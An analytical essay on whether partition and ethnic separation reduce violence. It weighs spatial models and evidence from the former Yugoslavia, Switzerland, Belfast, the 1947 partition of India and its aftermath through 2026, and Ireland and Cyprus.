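Lim, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2007), in *Global pattern formation and ethnic/cultural violence*, proposed that violence depends on the size of the patches in which groups live. In a well-mixed area, no group is large enough to impose its customs on public places. A group that fills a very large area can run its own affairs with little interference. Violence is more likely at intermediate sizes, where a group is large enough to set the rules but outsiders keep breaking them. In the original simulation, people's preference for neighbours from their own group produced islands and peninsulas, and the researchers looked for those of a critical size.

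Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues (2014), in *Good Fences*, apply the same idea to census maps instead of simulated people. They divide the map into a grid and record each group's share of the population in every cell. They choose a critical patch diameter, such as 24 km, and score every location by how closely its surroundings resemble an island of that size.

To calculate the score, Rutherford and colleagues give each surrounding cell a weight that depends on its distance *d* from the location and on the radius *r* of the patch, here 12 km:

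weight = (1 − d²/r²) × e^(−d²/r²)

A cell's weight is 1 at the location itself, 0.58 at 6 km away, 0 at 12 km and negative beyond that (−0.13 at 18 km, for example). For each group, the calculation takes the group's share of each cell minus everyone else's share, multiplies the difference by the cell's weight, and adds up the results. The location's score, called its propensity to violence, is the highest total for any group.

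Suppose there are only two groups, and scale the scores so that a perfect island of the critical size gets 1. The formula then gives these results:

| Settlement pattern | Score |
|---|---|
| The same mix everywhere, or one group everywhere | 0 |
| Centre of an island 6 km across | 0.16 |
| Centre of an island 24 km across | 1 |
| Centre of an island 48 km across | 0.20 |
| Highest point beside a long, straight border | 0.33 |

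Next, if a mountain range or political border blocks the line of sight from a location, the researchers replace the people behind it with a neutral population that has the same mix as the area nearby. An island with a good boundary around it therefore scores low. Finally, they predict violence wherever the score passes a threshold.

The model and Kaufmann's theory can make opposite predictions from the same map. If Serb and Croat villages alternate every few kilometres, the model classifies the area as well mixed and predicts peace, while Kaufmann would consider it extremely dangerous.

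### Testing the model in Yugoslavia and Switzerland

For the former Yugoslavia, the researchers compared the predictions with towns that news reports named as sites of violence. For every point on the map, they measured the distance to the nearest predicted violence and to the nearest reported violence, and correlated the two distances. The correlation was as high as 0.89 for the 2007 model and 0.87 for the later version.

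Switzerland was a test of whether the model could also predict peace. Using data for 2,634 municipalities, Rutherford and colleagues found that boundaries greatly reduced the highest score in the country:

| Map | No boundaries | With some boundaries | With more boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss language groups | 0.48 | 0.33 (mountains and lakes) | 0.22 (cantons added) |
| Swiss Catholics and Protestants | 0.57 | 0.42 (cantons) | 0.20 (districts of Graubünden added) |

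Cantons are Switzerland's self-governing regions, and the districts of Graubünden, a large canton, have unusual autonomy. When mountains and lakes were included, the highest score for language was in the north of the canton of Bern, next to the Jura mountains. French-speaking separatists carried out arson and bombings there from the 1960s, and part of the area became the new canton of Jura in 1979.

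The model's success in picking out the one Swiss region with a violent language conflict is weaker evidence than it looks. Rutherford and colleagues chose mountains as the boundaries for language and cantons as the boundaries for religion, partly after initial analyses. If they count both kinds of boundary for language, the score near the Jura falls to 0.22, barely above the 0.20 for the religious groups, who were at peace. They put the threshold for violence between 0.2 and 0.4, a range that includes both scores. They acknowledge that it is uncertain how far cantons separate language groups.

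*Promises and Pitfalls in the Spatial Prediction of Ethnic Violence*, a 2010 comment by Weidmann and Toft, criticised the 2007 paper. One reason for doubt is that the results hold for any critical diameter from 18 to 60 km. A patch 60 km across has eleven times the area of one 18 km across, so the data provide little evidence on whether a critical size exists, although Rutherford and colleagues present the wide range as a sign of robustness.

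The correlations can also give a false impression of precision. Neighbouring points are nearly the same distance from any town, so thousands of points do not provide thousands of independent tests. The researchers partly deal with this by comparing their predictions with violence placed at random, and the model does substantially better. A harder test would compare the model with a simple rule, such as one that predicts violence near any large minority. The researchers also concede that the news reports may be incomplete or biased and that the model leaves out many local factors.

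The Yugoslav results bear more directly on partition. The borders between Croatia, Bosnia, Serbia and Montenegro hardly lowered the predicted violence, because they did not follow the lines between groups. When the researchers added Slovenia and Macedonia, the correlation was 0.85 with political borders and 0.72 without them. Without the borders, the model predicted violence along the edges of both republics, where there had been none. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that these borders helped keep the peace. But Slovenia also had few Serbs for Belgrade to fight over, and an Albanian insurgency broke out in Macedonia in 2001, near the border with Kosovo.

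### Baghdad and Jerusalem

Violence in Baghdad fell after 2007. Two obvious explanations were that the United States had sent more troops and that Sunni and Shia families had fled the districts where they were in danger. Peter Galbraith, a former American diplomat who supported partition, wrote in 2006 that the partition of Iraq "has already happened" (quoted in Johnson).

Weidmann and Salehyan (2013), in *Violence and Ethnic Segregation*, simulated Baghdad to study how violence and segregation affect each other. Attacks drive civilians towards districts where their own group is dominant, and the new pattern of settlement changes where later attacks can happen. Such a model can show that sorting could reduce violence, but it is much harder to show that it did so in Baghdad, because additional US troops arrived while the sorting was under way.

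Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues (2014), in *Group Segregation and Urban Violence*, built a similar model of Jerusalem. They started from detailed data on where people lived, fit the model to the actual pattern of violence, and then ran it under several proposals for the city's future. Arrangements that reduced contact between the groups, including partition and limits on movement, tended to reduce violence. The size of the effect depended heavily on "social distance", roughly how far apart the groups feel.

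This is evidence for separation, but some of it follows from the model's own rules. If simulated violence starts when members of rival groups meet, keeping them apart is almost bound to reduce it. The model was also based on data from a city under one set of political arrangements. A real partition could change how people feel about one another, or give one side an army.

### Belfast's peace walls

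The British Army put up the first peace walls between Catholic and Protestant streets in Belfast in 1969, after serious riots. They were meant to be temporary, but many still stand, and the authorities built more after the 1998 peace agreement.

Mesev, Shirlow and Downs (2009), in *The Geography of Conflict and Death in Belfast*, mapped killings in the city from 1966 to 2007. Deaths were concentrated in poor neighbourhoods near the walls, where more than 90% of residents belonged to one community.

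The army built the walls where people were already attacking one another, and many families moved to streets dominated by their own community because they had been attacked or threatened. Since violence led to the separation (reverse causation), a link between walls and killings does not show that the walls caused the killings. A wall could halve the attacks on a street and still leave it more violent than a street without one.

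Comparing the same street before and after a wall is built doesn't fully isolate the wall's effect. Walls tend to go up after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been calmer anyway. Attackers may also go round the wall, making one street safer but another more dangerous. The best test would compare two streets with similar histories where the authorities walled only one, for reasons unrelated to violence, but such cases are hard to find.

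In *The determinants of low-intensity intergroup violence*, Balcells, Daniels and Escribà-Folch (2016) studied lower-level sectarian violence across Northern Ireland from 2005 to 2012. Incidents were most common in districts where the two communities were about equal in size, and where a district dominated by one community bordered a district dominated by the other. Segregation seems to have left plenty of violence along the boundaries between communities, though most of it was rioting and attacks on property, which were far less deadly than the violence of the 1970s.

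### From streets to states

These results are hard to apply to whole countries, mainly because neighbourhoods in the same city share a government. In Belfast, one police force can operate on both sides of a wall. After a partition, each side has its own police and perhaps its own army, with tanks that can break through a barrier that would stop a petrol bomb. Rutherford and colleagues say that their model applies to communal violence and not to international warfare, but partition can turn communal violence into international warfare.

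The Swiss results also concern borders inside a state. Lim and colleagues suggested, in a passage quoted by Klimentidis (2007), that boundaries between cultural groups need not restrict trade or become the borders of states. If the model is right, it supports something like autonomy, the arrangement that Chapman and Roeder consider riskiest. But Switzerland is rich, holds frequent referendums and has a long habit of compromise, and nobody knows how well the borders of its cantons would work without those advantages.

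Local research is more informative about what happens to people after a territory is divided. The evidence from Gali, for example, suggests that a government that inherits a minority can often keep the peace by policing the area and guarding the border, without expelling anyone. Village-level data can't show whether the state across the border will attack, because that depends on armies and allies.

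## India and Pakistan

The partition of British India in 1947 separated Hindus and Sikhs almost completely from Muslims in Punjab, but left large minorities on both sides of the border in Bengal. It did not settle which country would get Kashmir. India and Pakistan have since fought several wars, most of them over Kashmir, and they bombed each other as recently as May 2025.

### How the line was made

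About a quarter of undivided India's people were Muslim. Congress, Jawaharlal Nehru's party, wanted a strong central government for the whole country once the British left. Muhammad Ali Jinnah's Muslim League argued that Muslims were a separate nation and demanded a state called Pakistan.

In May 1946 the Cabinet Mission, a group of three British ministers, proposed a loose federation instead of partition. The central government would run only defence, foreign affairs and communications. The provinces would keep all other powers and form three groups, two of them with Muslim majorities, and any province could ask to reopen the terms after ten years. The Muslim League accepted, which suggests that Jinnah might have settled for less than a separate state. Congress accepted with reservations, mainly about whether a province had to join its group. In July Nehru said that Congress would enter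 the constitution-making assembly unbound by any agreement.

The plan had a commitment problem because the Muslim groups would have had their own governments but no army, and the departing British could not promise that a Hindu majority would keep to the deal. The League withdrew its consent and called a day of "direct action" for 16 August, when rioting in Calcutta killed about 4,000 people or more. By March 1947 Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs had also killed one another in eastern Bengal, Bihar and northern Punjab.

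Lord Mountbatten, the last viceroy, announced in June 1947 that Britain would hand over power on 15 August, ten months before its deadline. Cyril Radcliffe, a London barrister who had never been to India, arrived on 8 July to divide Punjab and Bengal. He chaired a boundary commission for each province, but the judges on them split along party lines and left the decisions to him. He had to separate adjoining areas with Muslim and non-Muslim majorities while weighing unspecified "other factors".

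The latest population figures available to Radcliffe came from the 1941 census, which most demographers distrust, according to *The Big March* (Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian, 2008). The census commissioner admitted that some partisans regarded his enumerators as tools of their faction. Radcliffe finished drawing the border in about five weeks. Mountbatten held the maps back until 17 August, so for the first two days of independence, people in the border districts did not know for certain which country they lived in.

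Critics often blame the bloodshed on the speed of partition. More time would have let the two governments move troops into place, and the joint force meant to keep order in central Punjab had too few men and lasted only a month. But if O'Leary is right that the threat of a border encourages armed groups to expel their neighbours pre-emptively, a delay would also have given those groups more time to do so.

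Radcliffe's line divided only territory Britain governed directly. More than 550 princely states, with about a quarter of the population, had their own rulers under British supremacy. Britain ended its treaties with them and urged each ruler to join India or Pakistan. Nearly all had joined one or the other by independence. The biggest exceptions were Hyderabad, which India took by force in 1948, and Jammu and Kashmir, whose Hindu maharaja ruled a population about three-quarters Muslim and hoped to stay independent.

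### Counting the missing

Nobody kept a register of those who died in Partition. Mountbatten, who had a reputation to protect, and his supporters claimed 200,000 deaths. The governor of West Punjab thought that 500,000 Muslims had died trying to reach his province alone, and the British high commissioner in Karachi estimated the total at 800,000. These officials relied on reports from districts where the police had collapsed.

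Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian used census records, matching old and new maps to get 287 districts that they could compare between 1931 and 1951. Arrivals were easy to count because census-takers in both countries asked people in 1951 whether partition had displaced them. About 14.5 million said yes: 7.3 million in India, 6.5 million in West Pakistan and 0.7 million in East Pakistan. The newcomers made up a fifth of West Pakistan's population.

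Departures were harder to estimate because no census recorded them. The researchers assumed that only minorities left, meaning Muslims in India and Hindus and Sikhs in Pakistan. They estimated how large each district's minority would have been in 1951 without partition and subtracted the number still there. They calculated the minority's expected growth from the majority's growth between 1931 and 1951, adjusted by the ratio of the two groups' growth rates from 1901 to 1921.

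Suppose a district in India had 100,000 Muslims in 1931, and the method predicts that their number would have doubled by 1951. If only 50,000 remain, 150,000 must have left. Adding up all the districts gives 17.9 million departures. Subtracting the 14.5 million arrivals leaves 3.4 million people missing. The researchers think most of them died, since few are likely to have moved to other countries.

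The figure of 3.4 million missing people is sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large numbers, one of them an estimate. If the true number of departures were 10% lower, the figure would fall to 1.6 million. The method also counts as missing anyone who changed religion to stay alive, including the many women whom men of the other community abducted and forcibly converted.

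The estimate for the Punjab border, about 2.1 million missing, is the more reliable one. It is close to the 2.2 to 2.9 million that another team of demographers found with a different method. About 16% of the Muslims who left their homes there went missing, as did nearly the same share of the Hindus and Sikhs. The study's estimate for the Bengal border is 1.3 million missing, but a famine had killed huge numbers of Bengalis in 1943 and 1944. The calculation removes those deaths only if the famine killed Hindus and Muslims at the same rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves warn against blaming partition for all of the missing in Bengal, where accounts of the time describe less violence than in Punjab.

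Estimates of the death toll differ partly because they count different deaths. Census-based estimates include refugees who died of cholera in camps, while officials' estimates of mob killings do not. The census evidence suggests that Mountbatten's figure of 200,000 is much too low as a total for all causes, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people were murdered.

### Why Punjab emptied and Bengal did not

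Minorities almost vanished from both halves of Punjab within four years, but most of those in Bengal stayed:

| Area | Minority | Share in 1931 | Share in 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Punjab | Muslims | 30% | 1.8% |
| Pakistani Punjab | Hindus and Sikhs | 22% | 0.16% |
| West Bengal (India) | Muslims | 30% | 19% |
| East Bengal (Pakistan) | Hindus and Sikhs | 30% | 22% |

The Muslim population of Amritsar district, in Punjab, fell from more than half a million to 4,000. Punjab and Bengal were about equally mixed, and Radcliffe divided them at the same time, so neither the mixing nor the new border alone can explain the difference between the two provinces.

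Government policy partly explains why partition went differently in Punjab and Bengal. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite historians who found that the Indian government helped people move across the new border in Punjab but tried to prevent an exchange of populations in Bengal. Punjab also differed because the border ran through the middle of the Sikh homeland and some Sikh leaders had armed followers.

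The army had also recruited far more heavily in Punjab, where many men had just returned from the Second World War. In *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?*, Jha and Wilkinson (2012) tested whether veterans made the ethnic cleansing worse. They could not simply compare districts with many and few soldiers, because the army might have recruited in places already prone to violence. Instead, they relied on the fact that the army sent some units to the front and not others for reasons unrelated to conditions in the soldiers' home districts.

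Mixed districts whose veterans had seen more combat had more ethnic cleansing of minorities and took in more migrants of the majority's religion. Jha and Wilkinson attribute this to the organisational skills men learn in combat. If so, much of the violence was planned and was more than just neighbours turning on one another in panic. That fits Posen's view that a militia's strength depends on cohesion more than on weapons. Their study can't show whether partition caused the violence, though, because every district studied went through partition.

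The size of a district's minority best predicted how many people left it, but distance from the border also mattered. Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate that an Indian district on the border had a share of the country's departures 0.36 percentage points higher than a district 100 miles away. This difference is considerable given that the average share across the 233 Indian districts in the analysis was only about 0.43%, although they call the effect relatively small.

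Refugees tended to settle in places that others had just left. Delhi lost about 450,000 people and gained about 500,000, who made up 28% of its population in 1951. The pattern was strongest in West Pakistan and probably arose because officials gave abandoned property to new arrivals. It also made the separation very hard to reverse, since a family that wanted to go home would usually have found another refugee family living in its house.

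### Four wars and an insurgency

In October 1947 tribesmen from Pakistan's north-west frontier invaded Kashmir with Pakistani help. The maharaja joined India in return for troops, and the two new countries fought until a ceasefire on 1 January 1949. India kept about two-thirds of the state, including the densely populated Kashmir Valley. The United Nations called for a vote on Kashmir's future, but it never took place.

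In August 1965 Pakistan sent thousands of infiltrators across the ceasefire line, hoping to start an uprising. Few Kashmiris joined in, and India responded by invading Pakistani Punjab near Lahore. The fighting killed several thousand soldiers and left the line almost where it had been. The war of 1971 began in East Pakistan, but the two armies also fought in Kashmir. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line. India recaptured most of them, and Pakistan withdrew the rest of its men under American pressure.

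The insurgency began inside Indian Kashmir in 1989. Many Kashmiris believed the authorities had rigged the 1987 state election, and some of the losing candidates' supporters went to Pakistan for weapons and training. By official Indian counts, the conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. Most of the Kashmir Valley's Hindu minority, probably more than 100,000 people, fled after militants began killing prominent Hindus.

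Kaufmann's complaint that nobody divided Jammu and Kashmir in 1947 is fair with respect to the wars, almost all of which were about who should own the state. But the armies did divide it in 1949, and the worst of the later violence took place in the Valley, where the great majority of people were already Muslims. They rebelled against the government that ruled them rather than against their neighbours. This fits the finding of Cederman and his colleagues about groups cut off by a border from a state their own people rule.

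Autonomy did not resolve the conflict over Kashmir either. India promised Kashmir wide powers of self-government when the territory joined India, took most of them back over the following decades, and in 2019 abolished the rest.

A better division in 1947 would have given the Kashmir Valley to Pakistan, but Indian leaders might never have agreed. Nehru's family came from Kashmir, and a Muslim-majority state inside India was evidence against Jinnah's claim that Hindus and Muslims were separate nations.

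### Bangladesh and the north-east

Pakistan began as two territories on opposite sides of India. Most people in both were Muslims. The east spoke Bengali and had slightly more people, but soldiers and officials from the west ran the country. In December 1970 an eastern party, the Awami League, won an outright majority in the national election. The military government refused to let it take power and in March 1971 sent the army to crush the movement for self-rule. About ten million refugees fled to India. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred thousand or fewer to three million, the Bangladeshi government's figure. India invaded that December and defeated the Pakistani army in under two weeks.

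Bangladesh and Pakistan have not fought since Bangladesh seceded in 1971, but the secession stranded an Urdu-speaking Muslim minority that had fled India for East Pakistan in 1947. They had mostly sided with the Pakistani army in 1971, and Bengalis killed many of them in revenge. Hundreds of thousands then spent decades in camps because Pakistan would not take them all.

In 1947 Radcliffe awarded the Chittagong Hill Tracts to Pakistan, although nearly everyone there was non-Muslim. The area later became part of Bangladesh, and hill peoples fought the Bangladeshi army from the 1970s until a peace accord in 1997.

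Besides the Naga revolt, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl link two other rebellions in India's north-east, in Tripura and Assam, to refugees from partition. Their evidence is most convincing for Tripura, a small state almost surrounded by Bangladesh. Bengali refugees arrived there after 1947 and again in 1971, the tribal share of the population fell from about half to under a third, and an insurgency followed. Rebels in Assam also objected to the growing number of Bengalis, but Bengalis had been moving there since long before partition.

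The link between partition and the Naga revolt of 1956 is much weaker than the direct one Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl claim. Naga leaders did not want to belong to India, whatever its borders, and they declared independence on 14 August 1947, a day before India became independent and before refugees could have displaced many people.

### The crisis of 2025 and the rivers

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India began Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes on what it described as terrorist infrastructure, including several targets in Pakistani Punjab. Pakistan retaliated with drones, missiles and artillery. The two sides agreed a ceasefire after four days, having acknowledged fewer than 100 deaths between them. The conflict would be too small to count as a war under Sambanis's threshold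 of 1,000 deaths, even though both countries have nuclear weapons and attacked each other's air bases.

The day after the Pahalgam attack, India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The treaty dealt with a problem that partition had created. Radcliffe's line ran through Punjab's irrigation system and left the headworks of some Pakistani canals in India. In April 1948 officials in Indian Punjab shut off the water to these canals for about a month.

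The Indus Waters Treaty, signed in 1960 after nine years of talks, gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80% of the total flow. India may use the western rivers for limited purposes, including hydropower. Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* explains that neither country can leave unless both ratify a new treaty. The treaty lasted through the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999.

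India has stopped attending the joint commission and sharing data on river flows. A court of arbitration ruled on 31 August 2026 that the treaty remains in force and that India cannot suspend it alone. India does not recognise the court and says it will not restore the treaty until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gives up its support for terrorism, according to *The river in between* (Khan, 2026). Naho Mirumachi, a specialist in water politics, told Khan that the ruling still carries diplomatic weight. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) cites her view that the treaty is still legally in place.

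So far, Pakistan's main loss has been information rather than water. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reports that India can use little more of the western rivers' water without new reservoirs. Vatsa writes in *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away.

The delay may be a poor guide to the future. Pakistan has said it would treat any diversion of its share as an act of war. While India lacks the dams, it can't gain much by breaking the treaty, so it is fairly likely to keep its promise. If it builds them, Pakistan will depend on India's goodwill in every dry season, and Pakistani generals will have a reason to act before the dams are finished. This is the same commitment problem that defeated the Cabinet Mission's plan, but between two nuclear powers. It also weakens Chapman and Roeder's argument that partition spares hostile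 groups from making joint decisions, since groups separated by a border may still have to share a river.

The ceasefire has mostly held. In July 2026, Indian troops exchanged fire for about two hours with people they said were militants crossing into Kashmir. Kunitsyna (2026), citing the Indian channel NDTV in the Russian outlet Vesti, called the exchange the first major breach since May 2025. In June, Singh (2026) reported in *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* that an unofficial diplomatic backchannel had quietly reopened.

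Relations were still poor in the autumn. CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026) reports that on 3 October each government summoned the other's top diplomat over a border incident the day before. Pakistan said Indian forces had killed two unarmed civilians. India rejected the accusation and said those involved had crossed the border illegally.

### Which explanation fits

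Critics of partition blame the new border for most of this violence. Kaufmann blames mixed populations, the collapse of British authority and the failure to settle Kashmir. Each explanation fits some episodes better than others:

| Episode | Blaming partition | Blaming mixed populations and an unsettled Kashmir |
|---|---|---|
| Riots from August 1946 to March 1947 | Fits only if the prospect of a border provoked them | Fits well |
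| Killings in Punjab from August 1947 | Fits well | Fits well |
| Less violence in Bengal in 1947 | Fits badly | Fits badly |
| Wars of 1947–48, 1965 and 1999, and the 2025 fighting | Fits, since partition created the two armies | Fits on Kashmir, but not on mixing |
| Kashmir insurgency | Fits partly | Fits badly on mixing |
| War in East Pakistan, 1971 | Fits partly, given Pakistan's shape | Fits badly |
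| Rebellion in Tripura | Fits well | Fits partly, since refugees made the state more mixed |

The killings in Punjab are the most important episode, but they are the least useful for choosing between the explanations, because the new border, the mixed villages and the collapse of the police were all present at once. The pattern of departures somewhat supports the critics. About a third of the people who left India came from within 20 miles of the new border, whereas most Muslims in the rest of northern India, and in the south, stayed. More than 30 million Muslims still lived in India in 1951. They have suffered repeated riots since, some of them terrible, but no civil war on the scale Kaufmann's theory would suggest. He could answer that his theory doesn't apply to them because most of their districts had never been through mass killing.

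Punjab after 1947 is Kaufmann's best evidence that separation can stop ethnic killing. Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims had killed each other there in enormous numbers, and the killing stopped once they were apart. But separation did not prevent later conflict. Indian and Pakistani armies fought across the Punjab border in 1965 and 1971, and Indian missiles hit Pakistani Punjab in 2025. In Indian Punjab, a Sikh separatist insurgency that began in the 1980s killed about 20,000 people.

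Punjab's religious populations were almost completely separated, yet India and Pakistan still went to war, so such a separation does not always prevent war between the resulting states. But it is impossible to tell from one case how many people would have died in an undivided India. The federation proposed in 1946 might have held, or it might have broken down within a few years into a civil war over the army and the central government, with no border for anyone to flee across. Comparing Punjab with Bengal is of limited help because both provinces were partitioned, and they also differed in their populations of veterans, their politics and the policies of the governments that took over.

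## Ireland and Cyprus: one partition left a large minority, the other almost none

In both Ireland and Cyprus, the majority wanted to leave British rule as one nation, and a smaller community feared living under that majority. The partition of Ireland left Northern Ireland with a Catholic minority of about a third, while the partition of Cyprus left almost nobody on the other community's side. About 3,500 people later died in the conflict in Northern Ireland, and very few have died in Cyprus since 1974. This looks like strong support for Kaufmann's view that incomplete separation makes partitions fail, but Northern Ireland was fairly quiet for decades despite its large minority, and Cyprus has had a much larger foreign army.

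### Why Northern Ireland got six counties

Protestants made up 26% of Ireland's population in 1911 and lived mainly in the north-east. Most were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, while most Catholics were nationalists, who wanted self-government or independence. When the British parliament was about to grant self-government, unionists formed a militia and in April 1914 smuggled in about 25,000 rifles. The First World War postponed that confrontation. From 1919, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought a guerrilla war against British forces.

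In December 1920 Britain passed a law giving Ireland two parliaments. Unionist leaders could have asked for all nine counties of the province of Ulster, but Catholics made up 44% of the population there, and the unionists doubted they could hold a majority for long. They settled for six counties, where Catholics made up 34%.

In an undivided Ireland, about 1.15 million people would have belonged to the religious minority. Partition left about 430,000 Catholics in the north and 327,000 Protestants in the south, so it reduced the number of people in a minority by only a third. Violence began before the new parliaments had met. In July 1920 loyalists (militant unionists) drove thousands of Catholics out of their jobs in Belfast, and nearly 500 people died in the city over the next two years.

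Under a treaty signed in December 1921, the south became the Irish Free State, a self-governing dominion of the British Empire. Nationalists who accepted the treaty then fought a civil war against those who wanted a fully independent republic, and about 1,500 people died. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl correctly count this war as a conflict that followed partition, but the border did not cause it. The two sides disagreed mainly about an oath to the British king, and both opposed partition.

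The treaty also promised a commission to adjust the border according to the inhabitants' wishes, as far as economic and geographic conditions allowed. Nationalists hoped to gain two of the six counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone, which both had Catholic majorities. Richard Feetham, the South African judge who chaired the commission, thought he had the power to make only small changes. His proposed border changes would have transferred about 31,000 people to the Free State and 7,600 to Northern Ireland. A newspaper published the plan in November 1925, the Free State's commissioner resigned, and the governments agreed to leave the border where it was.

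A more generous commission could not have separated the two communities either. If the Free State had gained all of Fermanagh and Tyrone, Northern Ireland would still have been 30% Catholic, because so many Catholics lived in Belfast and other eastern towns, and about 90,000 Protestants would have been in the Free State. Complete separation would have required moving huge numbers of people.

### Two minorities with different histories

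The Protestant share of southern Ireland's population fell from about 10% in 1911 to 7% in 1926. Many Protestants had left with the British army and civil service, and others had left because of threats or killings. Those who remained never rebelled. They were few and scattered, many were prosperous, and Britain did not want to take the south back.

Northern Catholics were a much larger group, and the southern state claimed the territory they lived in. Cederman and his colleagues found rebellion especially likely in this situation. The Unionist Party won every election to the Northern Ireland parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972. The party replaced proportional representation, first in local elections and then in parliamentary ones, with a system that favoured large parties. In the city of Derry in 1967, Catholics were about 62% of the voters, but unionists held 12 of the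 20 council seats because of how the party had drawn the wards. The government could intern suspects without trial, and its part-time police force was almost entirely Protestant.

Even so, Northern Ireland was mostly quiet from the mid-1920s to the late 1960s. An IRA campaign along the border from 1956 to 1962 killed fewer than 20 people and won little Catholic support. The Catholic minority grew only slightly, from 33.5% of the population in 1926 to 34.9% in 1961. A large minority may have made a conflict possible, but it can't explain why the conflict began when it did.

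The immediate trigger of the Troubles was a campaign for civil rights. In October 1968 police attacked a march in Derry with batons, and after serious riots the following August Britain sent in troops. Many Catholics welcomed the soldiers at first. Relations collapsed over the next three years, as the army searched Catholic districts, the government interned hundreds of people, nearly all of them Catholics, and in January 1972 soldiers shot dead 13 people at a demonstration in Derry. Almost 500 people were killed that year, the deadliest of the conflict.

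Republican groups such as the IRA, which wanted a united Ireland, carried out nearly 60% of the killings, loyalist groups about 30%, and the British army and police about 10%. About half the dead were civilians. The security dilemma was visible in mixed streets, where families fled to their own side. But the IRA was also fighting to end British rule, and Belfast's peace walls did not address that goal.

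In July 1972 British officials considered a contingency plan to finish separating Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland by redrawing the border and moving several hundred thousand people. Ministers rejected it, partly because it would have required ruthless force.

### The 1998 Agreement

Britain first tried power sharing in January 1974, with a government of unionists and moderate nationalists. A strike by Protestant workers brought it down after five months. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which kept the border but brought back power sharing, has lasted much longer. The first minister and deputy first minister, one from each side, have equal powers, and neither can stay in office without the other. The largest parties divide the other ministries in proportion to their seats.

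The Agreement also changed the terms of the dispute over sovereignty. Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom as long as a majority there wants it to, and the Republic of Ireland, as the south had become, gave up its constitutional claim to the territory. In return, Britain agreed to let Northern Ireland join the Republic if majorities on both sides of the border voted for unification. People in Northern Ireland can be British citizens, Irish citizens or both. Voters approved the Agreement with 71% of the vote in the north and 94% in the south.

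More than 150 people have died in attacks linked to the conflict since then, including 29 in a single bombing in August 1998, but this is far below the earlier rate. The shared government has worked less well. It did not function from 2002 to 2007, from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024, yet large-scale violence did not return.

Kaufmann's theory does not explain this peace well, since the two communities had not been separated. Catholics were a larger minority in 1998 than in 1969, and the two sides had fought for almost thirty years, which in his view hardens identities and makes shared government unworkable. Kaufmann could reply that the Troubles never reached the level of killing at which he recommends separation, and that the British state never collapsed, so its army could always prevent either side from overrunning the other. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that his theory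 was not meant for conflicts of this kind, which makes Northern Ireland a weak case for his argument about incomplete partitions.

### A vote on the border

In the 2021 census, 45.7% of people in Northern Ireland were Catholic or from a Catholic background, and 43.5% were Protestant or from another Christian background. At partition, Protestants had outnumbered Catholics by almost two to one. The change does not translate directly into votes, because more people now have no religion or do not identify with either side.

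Britain held a referendum on the border in 1973, but it settled nothing because everyone knew the outcome in advance. Nationalists boycotted it, and 591,820 people voted to stay in the United Kingdom and 6,463 for a united Ireland, in an electorate of more than a million, according to The Irish Times' *When is the time to trigger a Border poll?* (2026).

Under the 1998 Agreement, the British minister for Northern Ireland may call a referendum at any time if none has been held in the previous seven years. The minister must call one if a majority for unification "appears likely". The Irish Times' *How would a Border poll on Irish unity get called* (2026) explains that the Agreement does not specify how to judge this. The minister could look at opinion polls, election results or a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly. Britain has not published any criteria. The prime minister, Andy Burnham,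 said in 2026 that the issue would be "off the table".

Recent polls show more support for staying in the United Kingdom than for a united Ireland, but the size of the gap varies. A LucidTalk poll of 3,989 people in late October 2026 found 46% for staying, 42% for a united Ireland and 12% unsure. The Journal's *Just four percentage points between both sides of unity debate* reports that the gap was ten points in 2024 and seven in 2025. The average of polls over three years shows a much wider gap, with 48% for staying and 35% for unity. This is partly because the average includes older polls, and online panels and face-to-face surveys also tend to produce different results.

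Projections of when a majority will back unity vary even more. Republican News' *Irish unity momentum sets scene for referendum* (2026), from a site that campaigns for unity, suggests that a majority could arrive by late 2027. If the gap in the LucidTalk polls keeps closing by three points a year, the two sides will be level in early 2028. The Irish Times extended the trend in its own polling average and projected a majority in 2039, but warned that opinion may not follow a straight line. Slugger O'Toole's *Gradual growth in Irish unity support* (2026) notes that the LucidTalk poll has a margin of error of 2.3%, so a change of a point or two in one year may mean nothing. Katy Hayward, a political sociologist at Queen's University Belfast, told The Irish Times that many undecided people move towards the status quo when pressed.

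A vote for unity would end the partition and create a new minority. Northern Protestants would be about 12% of the island's people, and in the LucidTalk poll around three-quarters of unionists said they would find a united Ireland impossible to accept. Some would probably accept it in the end, since people often overstate their reactions in polls. But the south has shown little interest in making the change easier for them. In The Irish Times' *Voters open to Irish unity, but not enthusiastic about footing the bill* (2026), only 17% were willing to change the flag or anthem or rejoin the Commonwealth to reassure unionists.

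### How Cyprus separated before 1974

*Historical, Tactical, and Strategic Lessons from the Partition of Cyprus* (Lindley, 2007) traces the conflict to two incompatible goals. Many Greek Cypriots wanted *enosis*, union with Greece. Turkish Cypriots, about 18% of the population, feared this and increasingly wanted *taksim*, the partition of the island. From 1955, the Greek Cypriot group EOKA fought British rule. Britain recruited Turkish Cypriots as auxiliary police, and a rival Turkish Cypriot militia formed. About 600 people died.

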